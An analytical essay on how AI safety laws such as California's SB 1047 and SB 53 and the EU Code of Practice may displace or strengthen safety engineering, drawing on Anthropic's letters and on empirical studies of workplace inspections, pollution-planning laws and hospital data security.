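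A worker who sues an employer usually has far fewer resources than the employer, whereas the European Commission can demand information from companies and evaluate their models itself. If it uses those powers often, it won't have to rely on what companies write. California has no comparable routine checks, so symbolic compliance seems a greater danger there.

Displacement and symbolic compliance can also happen together. If the 60 required hours in the example all went to documents that removed no risk, the team could remove at most 14.1 units of risk in its remaining 40 hours. If the company instead hired lawyers to write the same documents, the engineers would keep their 100 hours and could still remove 22.4 units. The documents might look identical to a regulator in either case.

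### How compliance could strengthen safety work

The simplest way compliance can help safety is by increasing its budget. In the example, the outcome depended on whether the company paid for extra hours, and a law gives the safety team a strong argument for them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that practitioners often use the risk of breaking the law to win support and money for their work, particularly in companies with established compliance functions. Lawyers would therefore help engineers get funding, even if they later took up engineers' time in meetings.

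A law can also give engineers grounds to object when a manager wants to launch before the tests are finished, because the manager must answer a legal question as well as a technical one. The manager may still overrule the engineer, but it is harder to do so casually. This works only if the framework contains a promise specific enough for the engineer to cite.

A manager can agree to safety measures more easily when the law also binds competitors, because a careful company loses less if its rivals have to meet the same standard. Anthropic used this argument when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that without mandatory transparency, developers of increasingly powerful models could have growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The effect is limited if the standard covers only disclosure, since a rival can disclose weak testing and still launch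 first.

A legal minimum can help most at companies that have no safety plan. Anthropic made this point in a letter about SB 1047, the earlier California bill, noting that some companies had not adopted safety plans in 2024 and that others were vague about theirs. The gain at companies without a plan could be large because the first few hours of safety work remove the most risk.

A legal minimum for safety may reduce safety if it is set too low. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study two companies, one that builds a general model and one that adapts it. Overall safety can fall if the law requires the adapting company to meet a minimum below the level of safety the two would have reached anyway. The intuition is that the first company knows the second must do some safety work, so it leaves more of that work to the second. In the game, this can't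 happen if the minimum is at or above the level they would have reached anyway.

This mathematical result concerns an idealised pair of companies and a rule for the one further down the chain, whereas California's law and the Code mainly bind the companies that train the models. Still, it is a reason to think that even a modest rule might do harm, though it is natural to assume that laws that mostly copy existing practice cannot.

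Compliance can also force a company to look for risks it hasn't examined. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic counted this among the bill's benefits. It said companies would think seriously about which risks they could foresee if they had to write a safety plan and a court might examine that plan after a disaster. In the terms of the multitask model, writing the plan and doing the engineering would then help each other. But a company could also conclude that it is safer not to look if its findings could be used against it.

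### The dispute over SB 1047

Anthropic's letters about SB 1047 are useful because the company would have had to comply with the bill, and because it presented both sides of the argument. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. The original version would have let California sue a developer for an inadequate plan before any harm occurred.

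In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of a California Assembly committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The company agreed that developers didn't have adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on their own, but it objected to prescriptive rules enforced before harm. It argued that a regulator can require best practice in a mature industry because people know what that is, whereas in AI safety it was still a research question. Anthropic's leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. From this it argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models would probably do worse, and might require work that was burdensome, ineffective or both.

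Anthropic proposed instead that companies be required to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but that the state not decide what was in it. If defects in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the plan's quality would count in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Fear of liability would push companies to write good plans, and engineers would be free to change their methods as they learned.

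The letter also claimed directly that one of the bill's requirements could displace safety work. Anthropic said that the 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident was more likely to distract the people responding to it than to help, and asked for 15 days instead. It based this on its experience of deploying models but gave no figures or examples. SB 53 later adopted 15 days for most incidents, but New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, so their laws may eventually provide a test of the claim.

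Critics replied that Anthropic's changes would remove the bill's main means of preventing a disaster. Liability is a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. A developer worth $50 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to guard against the other $950 billion. A lawsuit also can't reverse a catastrophe. Critics also doubted that courts would judge a safety plan any better than an expert agency would. Edelman's research strengthens this objection, because it describes judges who couldn't observe what they had to assess and accepted the organisation's own procedures as an answer.

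Another disagreement was over how precisely a company should have to describe its tests. The bill called for enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Anthropic said this was unrealistic before a training run lasting several months, and that premature detail could lock the industry into poor methods. A critic could answer that a company unable to describe a test precisely may not be able to run it reliably either. Each point seems right for some tests. An automated set of questions is easy to write down in advance, but much of the value of open-ended investigation comes from following up surprises.

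After legislators adopted many of its amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and that compliance looked feasible for companies like itself. It still had doubts about the mandatory audits. A state agency would set binding requirements for the auditors, who would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including its vague language about reasonable care. Anthropic warned that the audits might not focus on the core safety questions if the state handled this badly. The multitask problem would then apply, because developers would have reason to work toward the auditor's checklist, as teachers do toward a school test.

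In its August letter, Anthropic also saw a weakness in relying on transparency alone, since companies could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It therefore wanted stronger incentives as well, such as liability, insurance rules or private regulators. It thought that prescriptive rules like those in aerospace and car making might make sense later, perhaps in as little as two to three years, which would be August 2026 at the earliest.

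When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. This is consistent with the July letter but less so with the August one, because SB 53 doesn't do much about a company that commits to very little. Anthropic did suggest improvements, including requiring more detail about tests and safeguards and letting regulators update the rules.

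Anthropic had an obvious interest in rules that suited its existing practices, and its evidence about its own burdens is hard to check. But it also said that a law with real obligations was probably worth having, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to say. The letters are best read as informed testimony about which duties would be a nuisance to engineers, but they don't show how those duties would have affected safety.

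*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett and several colleagues, examines how specific each requirement should be and who should specify it. It considers nine safety practices separately, including red-teaming, information sharing, model weight security and misuse monitoring. This approach is more useful than treating a whole law as either prescriptive or flexible, as much of this dispute does, because it lets a regulator be strict about one practice while leaving another open.

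A precise rule about encrypting model weights seems unlikely to displace anything valuable, because engineers understand encryption well and a company can meet a set standard without neglecting much else. A precise rule about how to red-team a model is riskier, because the best methods may change before the next release and testers who follow the rule may stop looking for problems it doesn't cover. But leaving red-teaming entirely to the company invites symbolic compliance. As a compromise, the law could require a certain amount of skilled testing by people who didn't build the safeguards, and let the testers decide what to try.

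### Automated compliance

AI itself may reduce the conflict between compliance and safety engineering. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little human help. O'Keefe and Frazier say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate about how much to regulate AI, and suggest that automation could make the choice easier for both sides.

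Their list of tasks includes filing transparency reports, keeping up with changes in the law, training employees and corresponding with regulators. It also includes engineering-level safety work, such as automated red-teaming and safety evaluations. They expect some costs and delays to remain. Some red-teaming needs people, AI agents can't physically guard a data centre, and a law that makes a company wait six months before releasing a model's weights will delay the release however good the software is.

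In the invented example, suppose AI took over 50 of the 60 hours of required tests and did them equally well. The team would then have 90 hours for investigation and would remove 26.7 units of risk, the same as if the company had hired people for 50 extra hours. So automation answers the objection about lost hours if the company lets its engineers keep the time. The company could instead cut the team or launch earlier.

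O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that legislators could delay some rules until the necessary tools exist, using what they call an "automatability trigger". Their example is a law on exporting models that would help a non-expert make a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that a generally available tool could identify such models with error rates of no more than 1% and at a price of no more than $10,000 per model. They acknowledge the main danger, that the risky models could arrive before the tool.

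Automating compliance is a much weaker answer to symbolic compliance, which O'Keefe and Frazier don't discuss by name, and could even make it worse. When a detailed safety report takes weeks of an engineer's time, it shows at least that the company paid some attention to safety. Once software can write an equally convincing report in minutes, a regulator can infer much less from it. The company also loses the chance that an engineer will notice a missing test while writing the report, unless the software can detect the gap and somebody acts on its warning.

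Another of their proposals raises the problem that Edelman's theory describes. They suggest that a company that properly uses an approved compliance system might face fewer inspections, or that a court might presume it had complied unless someone proved otherwise. A law might even treat proper use of the system as conclusive proof of reasonable care in a negligence case. The judges in Edelman's account made this kind of inference informally from a grievance procedure, whereas here the law would require judges to make it.

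As safeguards, O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to a company that misled or manipulated the system, and they say regulators must first be confident that the system achieves the desired safety results in practice. If regulators could establish that, the objection would be much weaker, because the approved system would be evidence of a real result. Workers had no such check to protect them from a useless harassment policy.

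Regulators can test some compliance tools much better than others. They can measure the error rate of a tool that determines whether a law covers a given model, because experts can work out the right answers for a set of models and compare them with the tool's. Experts have no similar set of right answers for whether a company's safeguards are adequate against attacks nobody has tried yet. An approved tool for that question would probably check whether the company runs known tests, which would again reward what is easy to measure.

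Automation might help more on the regulator's side. O'Keefe and Frazier say that automated compliance works best when regulators responsibly automate their own oversight too. An agency with capable AI and access to the model could rerun a developer's tests, try new ones and compare the results with the company's report. That would address the cause of symbolic compliance by making the company's practice easier to observe. The agency would need enough access, computing power and technical staff, which automating a developer's paperwork doesn't provide.

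### Technical measures chosen for their legal effect

The law can influence the technology itself, through lawyers' concerns, as well as how engineers spend their time, through tests and documents. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes technical measures that companies present as protecting the public but that may also help them avoid or shape regulation. It builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's observation, from the era of music file-sharing, that programmers can design software to reduce the burden the law places on them.

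Encryption is one example, because privacy laws usually apply to data that can identify a person, and a company may argue that they don't cover data it has encrypted. Yew and Judge describe a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard combined encrypted data to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought something in a shop. Google said that neither it nor its partners could see the other's personally identifiable information. The encryption could have protected customers from some intrusions while making a new kind of tracking possible.

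Companies can use federated learning in a similar way. It trains a model on users' own devices, so the company never gathers the raw data in one place. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that privacy technologies like this would make it difficult to show that it met the draft AI Act's requirements for datasets, or to give regulators direct access to them. Companies can also train models on synthetic data, which other software has generated, and then argue that rules on consent and copyright don't apply. In each case the engineers have built a real technical measure, and an outsider counting their hours would record them as privacy or safety work.

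Yew and Judge think that safety evaluations can serve a different purpose, influencing future laws. Developers describe their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but the science of evaluation as too immature for binding rules. Yew and Judge cite Anthropic's August 2024 letter as an example. Their warning is fair, because this argument could justify delay forever, but the letter is an awkward example. In it, Anthropic also treated the immaturity of the science as a reason to push companies to invest in it, listed that push as a benefit of the bill, and concluded that the bill was probably worth having.

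They also quote Anthropic's 2023 statement that its scaling policy would not alter current uses of Claude, as a sign that such frameworks may change little in practice. A more generous reading is that the policy might have had little to change at the time, because it required stronger safeguards once models reached certain levels of capability. Choosing between these readings would require looking at what the company did when a model reached the next level.

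A safeguard that a company installs purely to avoid lawsuits, such as a filter, may still stop attackers, and Yew and Judge explicitly leave open whether the measures they discuss work. The more serious problem arises when the legally convenient measure is worse than one the engineers would have chosen, as the improved filter might have been in the water company example.

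## Experiments and statistical studies of workplace and environmental regulation

The effect of legal pressure on safety is easier to study in factories than at AI developers, because there are thousands of factories and accidents happen in them every day. Some regulators have used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect, which comes close to an experiment. The best research measures the effects of government inspections. There is much weaker evidence on the effects of a company setting up its own compliance programme.

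### Random safety inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this random selection to estimate the effects of inspections. Inspectors usually go where there has just been an accident or a complaint. Those workplaces tend to be more dangerous than others, which can make inspections look useless. But injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects, which can make inspections look more effective than they are.

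The researchers studied 409 inspected firms, each with a single site and at least ten employees. They paired each with an uninspected firm in the same industry and part of the state, choosing the closest in size if several qualified. They then compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied.

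A review by the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as only "moderate", so Levine (2012) was slightly too generous when he compared the study to a clinical trial before a congressional subcommittee. The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Some of those firms might have been randomly selected but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. But injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, and the reviewers were confident that the inspections explained at least part of the fall in injuries.

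The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so the number of recorded injuries can rise even as a workplace becomes safer. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal regulator, OSHA, fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Incident reports from AI developers could be misleading for the same reason.

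Compensation claims also provide a rough test of displacement, because they can arise from any hazard, including those the inspector never looked at. If firms had fixed the hazards the inspector pointed out and neglected others, the neglect should have led to more claims. Total claims fell, so any displacement was smaller than the improvement.

The researchers also looked for harm to the businesses and found none. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference of roughly five firms that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effects on employment, payroll and sales were slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the sales estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall of as much as 8%. Levine argued that if most safety rules were expensive and useless, enforcing them would have produced high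 costs and few benefits, the opposite of what the study found.

The same researchers later ran a much larger study of federal inspections, using a proper lottery to choose which of 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research, summarises the results in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In the researchers' pre-planned analysis, an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years. This narrowly missed statistical significance, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect. The estimate was also conservative, because OSHA inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years.

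Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) reported a larger effect from the same programme in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The two estimates probably differ partly because of the longer period and partly because of how the researchers treated comparison workplaces that OSHA later inspected. Inspections look cheap even on the lower estimate. Each cost OSHA about $3,400, or about $1,400 per serious injury prevented on the higher estimate and $4,300 on the lower, not counting employers' spending.

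*Organizational and geographic spillover effects*, published by the Department of Labor, found that a random inspection at one site reduced the rate of serious injuries at the company's other sites by an average of 2.2%. If companies had responded by moving safety staff to the inspected site, injuries at the other sites should have risen. This is some of the most direct evidence against displacement in any industry, although it concerns safety effort moving between sites, not an engineer's time moving from testing to paperwork.

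These studies measure the effects of enforcement and provide little evidence about compliance departments. The Californian firms had an average of 34 employees, so many of them probably had no compliance officer. Levine suggests that inspections may work because firms fix the violations, learn from the inspector or become more aware of safety, none of which requires a lawyer or a written plan. The closest equivalent to these inspections in AI law is the European Commission's power to evaluate models itself, rather than the Model Report, which developers write themselves.

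The comparison with AI is also imperfect because a factory inspector may know more about machine guards than the owner of a small workshop does, while a frontier developer usually knows far more about its models than any regulator. An AI inspector would therefore have less to teach the developer, but could still make it harder for managers to put off fixing a problem.

Levine's method also can't measure the effect of the threat of inspection, since the uninspected firms faced that threat too. The effect of having an inspectorate could therefore be considerably larger than the effect of one visit.

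### Laws that require a plan

Environmental law offers a closer comparison with management-based AI laws such as California's SB 53. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and develop their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws set no limits on pollution and didn't tell factories which technology to use. Bennear (2007) studied their effects in *Are management-based regulations effective?*

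Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act is one example of this type of law. It requires factories to report their use of toxic chemicals every year, pay an annual fee, and write a plan every two years for using less, according to *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (2010), a study of the act. A planner trained and certified by the state must approve the plan. The planner's role is a little like that of the auditors in Illinois's AI law, except that the planner certifies the plan itself.

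Bennear used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants that had to write plans with changes at plants that didn't. Total releases of toxic chemicals fell more at the plants that had to write plans. Those plants were also more likely to engage in "source reduction", which means creating less toxic waste, for instance by switching to a less harmful solvent. A plant that only wanted to satisfy the regulator could have written a plan and left its production process alone, so the planning laws seem to have produced some substantive compliance on average.

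The plants report their own pollution figures, which is a serious weakness. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a paper on pollution-prevention plans, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. Plants may correct old underestimates if they expect a check, but may report whatever looks best if they don't. The increase in source reduction makes it less likely that Bennear's result is only creative reporting, but plants report those activities themselves too.

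Planning may also work better for pollution than for AI safety because waste costs money. A factory that tracks its solvent may discover that it is paying for solvent that evaporates, and the repair then pays for itself. An AI developer that reviews its safeguards will sometimes find a cheap improvement, but it will often find that it needs another month of testing before it can sell the model, which gives it much less reason than the factory to act on what it finds.

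### Promises under surveillance

Companies sometimes promise to regulate themselves without any law requiring it, as AI developers did when they published their first safety frameworks. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep such promises, using data on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

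Surveillance helped and threats didn't, perhaps because managers who promise reform to escape a penalty lose interest once the danger has passed, whereas frequent inspections keep their attention on it. But the plants that volunteered may also have been better run from the start. Threats weren't randomly assigned to plants, so the study can't fully separate these explanations.

Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises. A law based on companies' own plans may therefore not do the most good at careless developers. They have the most room to improve, but they may also be the least likely to carry out their plans. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

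For frontier AI, these results favour laws that let a regulator examine a company's internal practices over laws that only require the company to publish a document. The European Commission already has this power. California has no routine checks, so it is closer to the conditions in which Short and Toffel would expect companies' promises to remain symbolic.

### Compliance programmes

Companies' own compliance programmes are harder to study than government inspections because, unlike some inspections, they are not assigned at random. Much of the research also relies on surveys of managers and employees, which help show how people experience a programme but are weak evidence that it prevents harm.

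Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of Australia's largest businesses for *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*. Since 1991, the country's competition regulator had encouraged, and sometimes forced, companies to set up programmes for obeying competition and consumer law. Parker and Nielsen asked how far businesses had put such programmes into practice. This is a better question than whether they had a policy, but the answers were self-reported.

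The same 999 businesses said they worried a lot about how customers, shareholders, employees and business partners would react if they broke the law. These worries had little apparent effect on their behaviour, but the risk that somebody would actually complain did affect it. This difference is relevant to the argument that a frontier developer will keep to its published safety framework to protect its reputation. Reputation may matter more when somebody can notice a broken promise and has a way to report it.

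*Managing ethics and legal compliance* (Treviño et al., 1999), an American survey of employees at six large companies, provides some evidence about which kinds of compliance programme people take seriously. Programmes based on shared values worked best, particularly if leaders were committed to ethics, treated employees fairly and followed the company's policies. Programmes were most counterproductive when employees believed they existed only to protect top management from blame, or when the company expected unquestioning obedience.

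One reported benefit of a good programme was that employees became more willing to bring bad news to managers. A safety team at an AI developer depends on this willingness, because a red-teamer who finds a serious flaw two days before a launch has to tell somebody who doesn't want to hear it. Team members may put less in their safety reports if they think the company collects them mainly to defend its executives in court.

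A stricter, rule-based programme can still help. *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (Weaver and Treviño, 1999) studied employees at one large financial services company. Those who saw its ethics programme as an expression of the company's values gave better answers on seven outcomes, while those who saw it as a means of enforcing rules did so on four. An employee can see a programme as both, so a company doesn't have to choose between the two approaches.

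These results rely on the same person to rate the programme and describe how colleagues behave. An employee who likes the company may rate both highly, and one who has just lost an argument with a manager may rate both poorly. A programme could therefore appear to improve conduct even if it had no effect.

Other studies look at whether companies obey the law. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analysed about 3,700 American facilities, some of which had joined ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental effects. They found that joining improved compliance with government regulations. This is stronger evidence than an employee's opinion, but facilities choose whether to join, and those that do may already be better managed.

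Levine gave Congress an example of how misleading it can be to compare volunteers with other firms. OSHA runs a voluntary programme whose members have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but a low injury rate is a condition of membership. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates all adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. After two years some firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those firms can join, so the members will appear to have improved. Comparing companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice with those that didn't would have a similar weakness, because the signatories may differ in ways that signing didn't cause.

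*Compliance Management Systems* (Coglianese and Nash, 2021) reviews research on whether these systems make a difference in fields from workplace safety to finance and aviation. Firms with certain types of system had fewer violations and managed risk better, but the effects were modest. A checklist alone was not enough in large organisations, which also needed suitable attitudes among managers, a supportive culture and good information technology.

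A compliance programme can reduce violations without reducing accidents. For example, it might get every form in on time, which makes the work safer only if the forms lead somebody to change how it is done. A reasonable guess from this research is that a compliance team will make an AI developer better at following the law, and that the safety benefit will depend on how much useful engineering the law requires.

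### From frequent injuries to rare failures

Almost everything these studies measured was common and easy to count. The California study used 5,593 yearly observations of individual firms, in industries where people regularly get hurt. No comparable data exists for severe AI failures. Suppose, for illustration, that ten frontier developers each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. There would be one catastrophe every five years on average. A law that reduced the risk by 9.4%, as the inspections reduced injuries, would prevent about one catastrophe every 50 years. Such a law would be well worth having, but nobody could detect its effect by counting catastrophes.

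*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by the US National Academies, warns that reducing foreseeable workplace injuries may have little discernible effect on the risk of catastrophe, which can arise from several faults interacting. The report considers offshore oil platforms, where regulators try to prevent both injuries to individual workers and explosions that could destroy the platform. A company that made its stairs and helicopter flights much safer could still lose control of a well.

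The AI equivalent might be a developer that gets very good at stopping its chatbot from insulting people. That would be progress on a frequent problem and would show up clearly in the figures, but a regulator could learn little from it about whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon.

Even the pollution studies measured harm only indirectly. The National Academies note that chemical releases are easy to measure but less accurate as an indicator of risk. Measuring releases by weight treats a tonne of a mild irritant the same as a tonne of a potent carcinogen. The National Academies also warn of the "streetlight effect", in which regulators set targets for whatever they can measure easily, even if it has little to do with the larger problem. An AI law might have this effect if it required models to reach a minimum score on a standard set of dangerous questions.

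Inspecting a safety plan also takes much more skill than inspecting equipment. The American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities when the report appeared. They could carry out over 20,000 inspections a year because they worked from checklists. Canada's energy regulator, by contrast, said that auditing a single operator's management systems could take nearly a year. A frontier developer's safety framework needs this slower kind of inspection, so the low cost of OSHA's visits is a poor guide to the cost of enforcing AI law well.

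Regulators in high-hazard industries also study near misses, such as a gas leak that didn't ignite, because they are more common than disasters. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* suggests that data on near misses could help regulators monitor the effects of their rules, even if the data don't track major accidents closely enough to base a legal limit on. AI developers could measure how often attackers got past a safeguard or how long a known weakness stayed open. But a law that set a maximum for these measures would give developers a reason to look less hard for near misses.

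## Statistical studies of hospital data security under regulation

American hospitals are in some ways a closer comparison for AI developers than factories are. Hospitals' technical staff, like an AI developer's safeguards team, defend computer systems against attackers who learn and change their methods. The law also lets hospitals decide much of how to do this. HIPAA, the federal law that protects patients' records, sets a baseline of technical, physical and administrative safeguards, but its Security Rule does not require any particular technology, and each hospital decides which measures are reasonable and appropriate. The EU Code of Practice gives AI developers similar discretion.

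Researchers can also observe both the security technologies hospitals use and how often patient data is breached, because an industry database covers most American hospitals and disclosure laws make many breaches public. Outsiders have no comparable data on AI developers.

### Voluntary and mandated investment

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared proactive investment, which an organisation makes before it suffers a breach, with reactive investment, which it makes in response to one. The sample was 2,386 American hospitals over five years, according to Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

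The researchers used a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which organisations fail. It expresses each effect as a hazard ratio, so 0.96 means a 4% lower failure rate and 1.04 a 4% higher one.

The study's appendix estimates the effects of security investment by multiplying each control by its price and the size of the organisation, with antivirus software priced at $90 per user over three years and intrusion detection at $354.50. Where no law applied, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower (a hazard ratio of 0.960), while reactive investment made no detectable difference (0.998). Where a law applied, the reduction for each unit of proactive investment was only about 1%. The appendix doesn't convert these units into dollars, so comparing the percentages is more useful than considering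 their size.

Kwon and Johnson conclude that proactive investments do more good when organisations make them voluntarily. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the study, suggests this could be because an organisation under a mandate may try to satisfy the mandate instead of analysing the threats it faces, which would be a form of displacement.

But the same figures support a much more favourable view of the law. At zero investment, organisations under a law had a failure rate 79% lower than organisations without one, and this advantage shrank as proactive investment grew. Perhaps the law had already made hospitals adopt the most valuable measures, so each further dollar of voluntary investment achieved less. The study can't separate this explanation from displacement, since it compares organisations with and without legal pressure and doesn't observe why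 anyone bought a particular tool. The estimated drop in the effect of voluntary investment under a law is also imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size.

Another problem affects the comparison between proactive and reactive investment. Organisations that invest reactively have, by definition, already had a breach, and they may be easier or more attractive targets for reasons unrelated to when they invest. In a version of the model that compares the two groups directly, at the same total investment and with no law, proactive investors had a 94% lower failure rate, which is implausibly large as an effect of timing alone. Kwon and Johnson controlled for the number of beds and corrected statistically for self-selection, but this probably can't remove every difference between hospitals that have had a breach and hospitals that haven't.

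### Which hospitals benefit from compliance

An earlier study, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), suggests that the effect of compliance depends on how good a hospital's security already is. It used data from 243 hospitals to jointly estimate the effect of compliance on breaches and of breaches on compliance. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference in mature ones. A breach did, however, reduce compliance in the mature hospitals.

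Kroll, a security company, worked on the hospital survey behind much of this research. In *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*, it says that legal mandates improved protection "among the worst hospitals". It adds that organisations that maintained and regularly updated a security plan got far more from their security investments. Kroll sells help with such plans, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

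This pattern matches the invented example of the safety team, in which a testing requirement helped a careless developer and slightly harmed a careful one. It is harder to reconcile with Short and Toffel's finding that plants with poor legal records were the least likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. One difference is that those plants had volunteered, whereas HIPAA was mandatory for hospitals. Weak organisations may improve when the law requires it and still be bad at keeping voluntary promises.

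The main weakness of the 2013 study is that it measured compliance as managers perceived it, and managers may be wrong about whether their hospital obeys the law. *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011) illustrates this problem with a telephone survey of 250 healthcare organisations, in which managers and officers rated their compliance from one to seven. Organisations with audit policies, such as regular meetings to review security, rated their compliance higher but didn't have fewer breaches. Those with policies for preventing breaches had fewer breaches but didn't rate their compliance higher.

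That analysis found no significant relationship between compliance and breaches overall. But *Security Resources, Capabilities and Cultural Values* (Kwon and Johnson, 2012) applied a different statistical model to the same survey and found that each extra point of compliance raised the odds of having had no breach by about 30%. Because the result depends so much on the choice of model, it is a poor basis for saying whether compliance helps the average hospital. If compliance helps only weak hospitals, as the 2013 study found, an average across all hospitals could easily show a significant effect or none.

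Kwon and Johnson (2012), in *Security Practices and Regulatory Compliance in the Healthcare Industry*, give a better idea of what weak compliance looks like. They sorted 204 hospitals into three groups by which of 17 security practices they had adopted. Nearly all the hospitals had technical tools such as firewalls, including 93% of the 30 in the weakest group. But only 13% of the weakest group regularly audited how they shared patient data with outside organisations, compared with 90% of the strongest. In the weakest group, 97% had contractors sign an agreement about handling patient data, but only 20% had a training programme for those contractors.

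Signing an agreement without providing training may well be symbolic compliance, but it could also reflect a lack of money. The weakest group consisted mostly of critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural. Frontier developers can't blame a lack of money to the same extent, although a safety team at a rich company can still be understaffed.

### Symbolic and substantive adopters

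*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) is an attempt to measure symbolic compliance in hospitals, starting from a premise close to Edelman's theory. It covers more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. For each hospital, the researchers counted how many of ten security technologies, such as encryption and fingerprint scanners, were in use each year.

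The researchers couldn't observe whether staff used these tools properly, so they inferred it with a growth mixture model. The model assumes that the hospitals belong to two hidden groups, each with its own curve for the chance of a breach over the years and its own relationship between security tools and breaches. It finds the curves that best fit the record of breaches and estimates each hospital's probability of belonging to each group. The chance of a breach climbed steeply in one group, which the researchers called symbolic adopters, and levelled off after 2006 in the other, which they called substantive adopters.

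A further step tested which characteristics predicted membership of the symbolic group. The table converts the study's coefficients into odds.

| Characteristic of the hospital | Odds of being a symbolic adopter |
|---|---|
| For-profit | About 83 times as high |
| Faith-based | About twice as high |
| Twice as old | 45% higher |
| Ten more hospitals in the same health system | 18% lower |
| Twice as many beds | 28% lower |
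| Ten points higher on an index of adopting rare technology | About half |
| Teaching hospital | 85% lower |

The researchers had predicted all of these except the last. They expected teaching hospitals to neglect security in favour of education and research, but later suggested that such work may need good computer systems.

Security tools didn't reduce breaches among either symbolic or substantive adopters. Across all hospitals, those with more tools were more likely to have a breach. This relationship grew worse over time among symbolic adopters but didn't change significantly among substantive adopters. Substantive adoption therefore helped by avoiding this deterioration, and the benefit took at least a year to appear. With an average number of tools, the two groups had about the same chance of a breach in 2005, but the symbolic group's chance was 9 percentage points higher by 2009 and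 38 points higher by 2013.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the model used breaches to form the groups. It put hospitals whose breaches increased into one group, so it is unsurprising that this group had more breaches. The independent evidence for calling that group "symbolic" is that most of the predicted characteristics mattered. But small, old hospitals might also have more breaches because they have less money or older equipment, even if their staff take security seriously.

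The symbolic group must also be quite small. Only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013, so if the symbolic group's chance of a breach was at least 38%, it can't have contained much more than one hospital in twenty. The study seems to have found a minority of hospitals with persistent trouble, and we can't infer from it how much of an ordinary hospital's security is symbolic.

The method of counting breaches makes the results even more fragile. When a health system had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it against every hospital in the system, because most hospitals share a patient database with the rest of their system. This is defensible, but it gave them 515 affected hospitals by 2010, whereas Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in the same sources. It may also explain why Angst and colleagues' count rises from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and falls to 37 in 2007, since a single breach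 at a large chain could add dozens of cases. The claim that substantive adoption takes a year to work relies on those years. The researchers got similar results when they reran the analysis without 2005, but 2006 was still in the data.

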